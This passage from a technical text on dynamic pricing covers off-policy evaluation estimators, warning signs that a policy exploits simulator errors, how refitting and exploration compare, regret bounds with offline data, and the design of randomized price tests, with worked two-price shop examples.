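A firm may not need an exact revenue figure if it only wants to pick the best of several policies. Rawat tested how well the three estimators do this in an artificial market with 40 customers per episode. The firm chooses one of six discounts for each customer, from 0% to 25%. Customers compare their discount with the average of those already given in that episode, so large early discounts reduce later demand.

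The six candidates were no discount, a fixed 5%, a fixed 10%, the current rule (which maximises immediate profit), random discounts, and a policy trained by conservative Q-learning. There were three logs of 500 episodes each. In the first, the firm had chosen discounts at random. In the second, it had followed the current rule but chosen at random 30% of the time. The third mixed seven past policies, each with the same share of random choices. The next table shows the regret from deploying the policy with the highest estimate, averaged over ten repetitions, with the rank correlation between estimated and true values in brackets.

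| Log | Direct method | Doubly robust | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 0.210 (−0.04) | 0.175 (0.05) | 0.265 (−0.30) |
| Current rule | 0.246 (−0.33) | 0.181 (−0.17) | 0.326 (−0.65) |
| Seven past policies | 0.038 (0.70) | 0.073 (0.42) | 0.268 (0.03) |

Picking one of the six policies at random would give an average regret of 0.203, about 5% of the best policy's value. With the first two logs, no estimator did much better than that, and importance weighting did worse.

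The random log failed even though it contains every discount for every kind of customer. Random discounts average out, so customers in that log nearly always expected a middling discount. A policy of no discounts leads customers to expect none, and 75% of the situations it reaches lie in the lowest 1% of the log's range or below it. The direct method had to extrapolate there, as the average estimates show.

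| Policy | True value | Direct method, random log | Direct method, seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 3.95 | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| 5% discount | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| 10% discount | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Random discounts | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Current rule | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.66 |

On the random log, the trained policy had the highest average estimate although it actually ranks fourth, and the best policy was underrated. Importance weighting failed instead because multiplying weights over 40 customers left almost all of the total weight on one or two episodes. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², was about 1.5 out of 500 for the best policy.

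The seven past policies had led customers to expect a range of discounts, so their log covered the situations the candidates would reach. Four of the six candidates were among those seven policies, which made the task easier. But the direct method was also accurate for the trained policy, which was not among them, so the wider coverage probably helped as well. These results come from one artificial market, and the size of the errors would differ elsewhere. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) also stress in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that accuracy depends heavily on the policy that collected the data.

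### Warning signs

Several checks can reveal a doubtful policy before any customer sees its prices.

- Simulated revenue keeps rising during training, but revenue in a separately built simulator does not. A real improvement should appear in both, while a gain from one model's errors usually won't. If the two-price shop trains on the exponential curve and moves from 14 to 19, simulated revenue rises from 612 to 639. On the straight line it falls from 588 to 513.
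- The policy's prices gather at a limit. As with price caps, the limit then determines the price, so the firm needs other evidence for it.
- Many of the policy's decisions fall outside the support. No record can correct the simulator there, and the doubly robust estimate simply repeats the simulator's prediction. The average weight gives a quick measure of how many decisions are affected.
- A few records carry most of the weight. The estimate then depends on a handful of sales that may have been lucky. A low effective sample size reveals this even when every price has some support.
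- The predicted gain is implausibly large. No supermarket is likely to more than quadruple its profit on beer by changing prices, so a forecast of 361% points to an error in the model or in the choice of prices.

None of these signs proves that a policy is bad, and a policy without any of them can still lose money. The first check is the easiest to misread. For example, when the two-price shop raises its price from 10 to 14, predicted revenue rises on both the exponential curve and the straight line, but true revenue falls from 540 to 252.

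### Errors that two simulators share

Two simulators fitted to the same log share any errors that come from the log, such as those caused by unrecorded busy days, stockouts at low prices or unlabelled promotions. Neither simulator reflects changes in the market since the log ended, such as a new competitor.

The two simulators also share chance errors. In the Expedia data described earlier, the highest fare looked profitable because of four tickets, and any flexible model fitted to those records would tend to overrate it. Fitting the simulators to separate halves of the log removes this shared noise but none of the other errors.

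Two simulators of the same type also extrapolate the same way, so if both use boosted trees, their agreement at a price of 14 is no evidence that either is right. Boosted trees and a straight line disagree at that price, which at least shows that the log doesn't determine demand there. A second simulator used as a check should therefore be a different type of model, fitted where possible to records with different flaws, such as sales from another region where someone else set the prices.

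## Testing prices in the market and refitting the simulator

A sales log has no data on demand at prices nobody has charged, so at some point the firm has to charge new prices and see what sells. It can then refit the simulator to those sales and retrain the policy. But a deployed policy produces sales records only at the prices it sets, so refitting corrects only some of the simulator's errors.

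### Errors that sales correct and errors that persist

Suppose the two-price shop trains its policy on the straight line and charges 14. The simulator predicts sales of 42 units, but the shop sells 18. If sales vary as random arrivals do, sales with a mean of 42 have a standard deviation of about 6.5, so a single period is strong evidence that the simulator is wrong. Each period at this price costs the shop 288 in lost revenue.

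How much the new evidence helps the shop depends on which model it refits. A simulator that joins the observed averages with straight segments now matches the true demand curve between 10 and 14, and the policy goes back to 10. A single straight line adjusts much more slowly. After 9,900 periods at the old prices and 100 at 14, as in the earlier log, revenue on the refitted line peaks at a price of about 11.7, where the shop earns 455. By then the shop has lost 28,800, and its price is still too high.

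An underestimate doesn't correct itself. In the earlier variant, demand stays at 54 units up to a price of 12. If the simulator predicts only 36 units at 12, the policy stays at 10, where the shop sells 54 units as predicted but earns 108 less per period than it would at 12. Another thousand periods at 10 would make the simulator look more accurate without adding any records at 12. Penalties on uncertain predictions and strict price caps have the same side effect, since they keep the firm from trying the prices that would show they are too cautious. A firm that refits for years should therefore expect most of its large remaining errors to be underestimates.

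Even a model of the right form can get stuck. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study a seller who knows that demand is a straight line with normally distributed noise, updates its beliefs correctly, and takes into account that trying a price now may improve later decisions. In each period, its precision about the slope grows by roughly

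(today's price − average past price)².

As the seller becomes more confident, its price settles, this gap shrinks, and the seller stops learning about the slope. For any fixed discount rate on future profit, the seller provably ends up with a wrong slope with probability one.

Suppose true demand is 1 − p and there are no costs, so the best price is 0.5 and earns 0.25. A seller who believes that demand is 1.2 − 1.5p charges 0.4 and earns 0.24. Both lines predict sales of 0.6 at that price, so the seller never sees a result that contradicts its belief. *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) uses the term "uninformative price" for a price where all the candidate demand curves cross. In simulations with this true demand, which has a slope of −1, Kaji and colleagues found median slope estimates of −1.57 and −0.66 after 1,000 periods, depending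 on the seller's starting beliefs.

The loss in this example is only 4%, and the result has limits. A seller who cares only about average profit over an unlimited future can afford to learn the slope. Outside data, compulsory experiments or price changes made for other reasons could also supply the missing variation. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) cites a 2015 result by den Boer and Zwart for sellers with limited stock and repeated selling seasons. These sellers can learn by using a slightly modified version of the rule that charges the price that looks best, because the best price changes with the stock left. A hotel therefore gets some price variation without experimenting, but the two-price shop doesn't because it has ample stock.

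### Refitting, exploring or experimenting

Parikh and colleagues at Amazon compare four strategies for a firm whose simulator described the past correctly but whose market may have changed since.

- Keep the policy and never refit the simulator.
- Refit the simulator, but only from the policy's own data.
- Explore continuously, so that any store or machine may try another action at any time.
- Run a bounded experiment, which assigns other actions at random to a sample of units for a period fixed in advance, while the rest follow the current policy.

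These strategies differ in how much simulated revenue the firm will give up by departing from the policy. It accepts no loss under the first two, any loss under exploration, and a loss up to a chosen limit in an experiment.

If nothing has changed and the simulator is right, no strategy beats keeping the policy. The danger is a change that affects only untried actions. Suppose the shop earns 540 at a price of 10 and would at first earn 432 at 12, but every period at 10 wins regular customers who raise the potential revenue at 12 by 2. After 54 periods the two prices are equally good. Over N periods, a shop that stays at 10 earns less than the best plan by at least

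D × ((N − T₀)/2)² − D/4,

where D is the rise per period, here 2, and T₀ is the time at which the prices become equally good, here 54. The loss is about 20,000 over 254 periods and about 80,000 over 454, so it grows with the square of the time that has passed since T₀. Refitting every day makes no difference, because revenue at 10 never changes and the log gains no record at 12.

Detecting such a change costs money even when the market hasn't changed, because the seller has to try the other price. If each period at that price loses at least c in an unchanged market, a method that raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real change with probability β must lose at least c × (1 − α − β) on average in that market. With c = 108, α = 5% and β = 20%, the minimum is 81. Noisy sales make the actual loss much higher.

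Parikh and colleagues then simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. The policy chose one of six order quantities rather than a price. Mistakes cost little if unsold items stayed saleable for four more days, and a lot if items lasted one day and cost more to dispose of. In the first two rows of the table, demand rose above what the old policy stocked, so its sales did not show the profit on larger orders. The figures are medians over five speeds of change, with half of the change taking between two and 230 days. The last row is one of the simulations without any change.

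| Expensive mistakes | Refitting from own data | Exploration, optimistic | Exploration, Thompson sampling | Bounded experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand changes in all or most zones | +51% | +35% | +50% | +72% |
| Demand changes in few zones | +16% | −5% | −42% | +11% |
| No change | +1% | −26% | −95% | −1% |

The percentages compare each strategy with never refitting. Optimistic exploration adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, while Thompson sampling chooses actions using a randomly drawn version of the simulator. When mistakes did little harm, no strategy gained more than 4%.

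The experiment did best when the change was widespread, and it did little harm when there was no change. An experimenting strategy came first in 16 of the 25 simulations with widespread changes and expensive mistakes, and Thompson sampling came first in eight. These 25 include simulations where part of the change was visible in the policy's own data. The experiment's advantage over refitting came mostly at moderate speeds of change and also depended on the size of the fleet. With 27 machines and random rather than average sales, a similar experiment led refitting by only 0.8% to 4.5%.

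Refitting from the policy's own data worked as well as it did because the simulator modeled demand as a mixture of low, middle and high regimes, each with a known response to every order quantity. Sales at the usual quantities were therefore informative about larger ones. A simulator that learned each quantity separately would have kept its old prediction for every quantity the policy hadn't tried. Few firms know this much about how their customers would respond to untried prices.

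An experiment also produces data that are easier to use. If an exploring program charges a price of 12 more often in stores where that price has sold well, average sales at 12 will overstate demand across all stores. Importance weighting can correct this, but only if the program recorded the probability of each price and every probability was above zero. In an experiment with equal, fixed probabilities, a plain average of sales at each price is enough.

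The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and for estimating its cost, but choosing which experiment to run by simulated gain did no better than choosing at random. The cost estimate can also be badly wrong in the cases that matter most for model exploitation. The shop's straight line predicts revenue of 576 at a price of 12, which makes a test of that price look like a gain of 36 per period, so a limit on simulated losses would never stop the test. The true loss is 108 per period. Parikh and colleagues allow for this in their theory, where the real loss can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the simulator's error. A firm should therefore also limit the loss it measures in actual revenue.

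### How much the old log leaves to learn

Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, work out how much revenue a seller must lose while learning, given the log it starts with. They assume straight-line demand and unlimited stock. Let T be the number of future periods and n the number of past records. Let σ be the standard deviation of the past prices, and δ the distance between the average past price and the best price. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable total regret is

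min( √T, T / (nσ² + min(n, T) × δ²) ).

Without a log of past sales, this rate is √T. If all past prices were the same, σ is zero. In that case, with T = 10,000 and δ = 1, the first 100 or so records don't lower the rate. From there to about 10,000 records, regret falls in proportion to 1/n. Further records at the same price add nothing, because the seller already knows sales at that price and lacks only the slope of demand. If past prices varied, nσ² keeps growing, so more records keep helping.

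The role of δ is more surprising. Doubling the distance between past prices and the best price cuts the regret to a quarter where that term dominates, so a seller whose old prices were nearly right has the most to lose from learning. To find the slope, it must move away from its old price, and this also takes it away from the best one. A seller who never moved would lose almost nothing in this case, but it would lose heavily if the old price were wrong, and the theory considers only methods that do reasonably well in both cases. (There is one exception to the formula. If past prices were widely spread and their average was extremely close to the best price, the smallest regret is Tδ², about what the seller would lose by charging that average throughout.)

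Their method reaches this rate by deliberately seeking out optimistic predictions, the opposite of pessimism. It keeps every demand line that fits the data reasonably well and charges the best price under the most favourable one. This works because, after a disappointing result, the method drops the lines that predicted a better result. The first price it charges is whichever end of the permitted range is farther from the average past price. For the two-price shop, that would be 30, and charging it for one period would cost 540.

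The formula is also misleading for the shop because it assumes straight-line demand. The shop's log is so long that nσ² is very large, which implies that almost nothing remains to be learned, even though the shop's line leads it to charge 14.

An old log can also describe a market that no longer exists, for example because a competitor has changed its prices. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, suppose that the old demand parameters differ from the current ones by at most V. For a seller that records no customer or product features, their rate becomes

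min( √T, V²T + T / (S + min(n, T) × δ²) ),

where S measures the spread of the old data, much as nσ² did. More old records reduce the last term but not V²T. The log therefore improves the rate only if V is below about T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 periods. At V = 0.05, the bias term is 25, compared with 100 for a seller who ignores the log.

If the firm doesn't know an upper limit on the bias, no method can guarantee an improvement over ignoring the log. Zhang and colleagues offer a compromise with a setting α between 0 and ½. Its regret is at most about T^(1−α), and falls to about T^α if the true bias is small enough. With T = 10,000 and α = 0.4, regret is at most about 250 and falls to about 40 if the bias is small enough, compared with about 100 for ignoring the log. The firm can partly check the quality of its log by charging an old price again, which is one reason to include the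 current price in any test of a new one.

### A procedure for a price test

1. Choose one or two new prices just beyond the logged range, where plausible simulators disagree about revenue, and keep the current price as a control.
2. Assign the prices at random to periods or places.
3. Decide what revenue difference would justify a change, and calculate how many periods are needed to detect it.
4. Set a limit on the revenue the test may lose, measured against the control.
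5. Stop when the planned number of periods is complete or the loss reaches the limit, whichever comes first.
6. Refit the simulator, repeat the coverage checks, and move the price cap only as far as the test supports.

*Science of price experimentation at Amazon* (Cooprider and Nassiri, 2023) describes price tests at Amazon, which randomises products because it does not show different customers different prices at the same time. Randomly assigning each product the new or old price every day shrinks standard errors by about 60%, but a low price today can raise demand tomorrow, which distorts the comparison. Amazon therefore also uses a crossover design, in which half of the products get the new pricing for three weeks while the others keep the old, and then the groups swap. The analysis leaves out the first week of each period, when the previous prices may still affect demand. This design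 shrinks standard errors by 40% to 50%.

Randomising by product or place distorts the results if customers can switch. When a shop raises the price of one coffee and not another, some buyers move to the other, so the test exaggerates how many sales the shop would lose by raising both prices. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) describes this as the control group taking sales from the treated group, or the reverse. In one Amazon experiment, a standard analysis estimated that the new prices added 1,420 units a day. Allowing for related products reduced the estimated direct effect to 936 units, while products that kept their old prices lost an estimated 404. In a test of guest fees on Airbnb, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) found that such effects made up at least 32.6% of the estimate.

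The usual remedy is to put close substitutes in one cluster and give the whole cluster the same treatment. This reduced the bias by 30% on average in Cooprider and Nassiri's numerical study. But clustering leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the test has to be larger or run longer. If customers of a chain of shops visit several branches, the equivalent is to randomise whole towns.

Amazon uses its pricing experiments mainly to decide whether to launch a new policy, and Cooprider and Nassiri say that it generally does not use them to measure price elasticity. To correct a simulator, a firm needs to randomize the prices themselves, not just which policy sets them. If it is comparing two policies, it should also avoid refitting both on pooled data during the test, because each would then learn from sales made under the other.

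### Testing a price of 12 against 10

The two-price shop's customers do not remember past prices, so it can randomise by day. It takes the days in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which day of each pair gets a price of 12. Suppose it would change its price for a gain of 27 a day, which is 5% of its current revenue. The number of days needed at each price is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁₀ + v₁₂) / 27²,

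where v₁₀ and v₁₂ are the variances of daily revenue at the two prices. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 27.

If sales vary as random arrivals do, their variance equals their average. At a price of 10, the variance of revenue is 10² × 54 = 5,400. The shop doesn't know sales at 12, so it plans with 45 units, the number at which both prices earn 540. The variance is then 12² × 45 = 6,480, and

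n = 7.84 × 11,880 / 729 ≈ 128.

The test needs 128 days at each price, or about eight and a half months in total. Ten similar shops with separate customers could finish it in 26 days. To detect a difference of 54, one shop would need 32 days at each price. Real sales usually vary more than random arrivals alone would cause, and if the variance is twice as high, all of these test lengths double. The shop should therefore estimate the variance from its log.

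A loss limit would save most of the cost of testing a worse price and rarely stop the test of a better one. The full test would cost the shop 128 × 108 = 13,824, since a price of 12 really earns 108 a day less than a price of 10. Suppose the shop ends the test once the days at 12 have earned 2,160 (four days' revenue) less in total than the days at 10. At the true loss of 108 a day, this happens after about 20 pairs of days. Bad luck would end the test early about 7% of the time if the two prices earned the same, and almost never if 12 earned 27 a day more.

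The shop should not end the test early just because 12 looks good. If it checks the results every day and stops at the first significant gain, it has many chances to mistake noise for a real gain, much as it would if it chose the highest of many noisy estimates. Statistical methods for continuous monitoring allow early stopping, but they require stronger evidence at each check. Stopping at the loss limit also biases the estimate. Because the test ends when results look bad, sales at 12 will look somewhat lower than they are, and the shop should allow for this when it refits the simulator.

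How many other prices a test rules out depends on what else the shop assumes about demand. Suppose the test shows sales of about 36 units at a price of 12. If demand never rises with price, the shop can sell at most 36 units at any higher price. This rules out higher prices up to 15, but a price of 30 could still earn 1,080. If the failure rate also never falls as the price rises, every price above 12 earns less than 12 does. A price of 11 remains possible in both cases and could earn up to 564 under the two assumptions together, so it is the natural next price to test.
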